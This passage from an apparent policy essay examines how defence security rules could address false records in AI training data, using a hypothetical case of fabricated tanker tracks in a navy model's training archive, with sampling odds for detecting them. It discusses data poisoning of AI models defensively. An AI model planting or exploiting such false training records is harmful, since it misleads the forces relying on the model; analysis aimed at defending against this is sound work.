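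Existing security rules can also cover more than critics sometimes suggest. Under zero trust, which the NSA recommends, no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network. A force could treat data the same way and isolate each delivery, even from an approved vendor, until someone had checked it. NIST's main catalogue of security controls already includes checks on inputs, and its control on provenance covers data as well as equipment. Under section 1513, the department could require contractors to list the source of every training set and pass on notices about false records. Several of these measures would help in the tanker case. The official who authorised the navy's system would see that it depended on unverified tracks, and a notice from the company would work much like a patch.

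Some proposals would not stretch the rules this way. An amendment in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1* would have the Army spend three years testing automated "data security posture management" for its AI systems. Such tools generally identify where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can open it. They could help catch an insider, but they would not flag a false track that authorised users had stored in the right place.

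### What an extension would leave open

Rules could close some of the remaining gaps. Congress or the department could state that section 1513 covers companies that sell data for training, and require them to report false records they discover later. The department could name an owner for each training set and adopt an incident programme like the one in the House draft. It would also have to keep its records long enough to investigate errors found late. In the tanker's case, five months pass before training begins, and the navy might use the model for another year before anyone notices the error, so the evidence would be gone if the department kept its records for only a year.

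It is harder to find out whether an authentic record is true. That takes an independent observation, such as a radar image, and nobody has one for every ship every day. Suppose an archive contains 100,000 tracks, 20 of them false, and analysts check 500 at random against satellite images. They have about a 10 percent chance of checking at least one false track. If they can narrow the search to the tracks of 2,000 tankers with a history of suspicious voyages, and all 20 false tracks are among them, the same 500 checks would include about five. A navy could then correct those five, but the next model would still train on the other 15 as ordinary ships waiting at sea.
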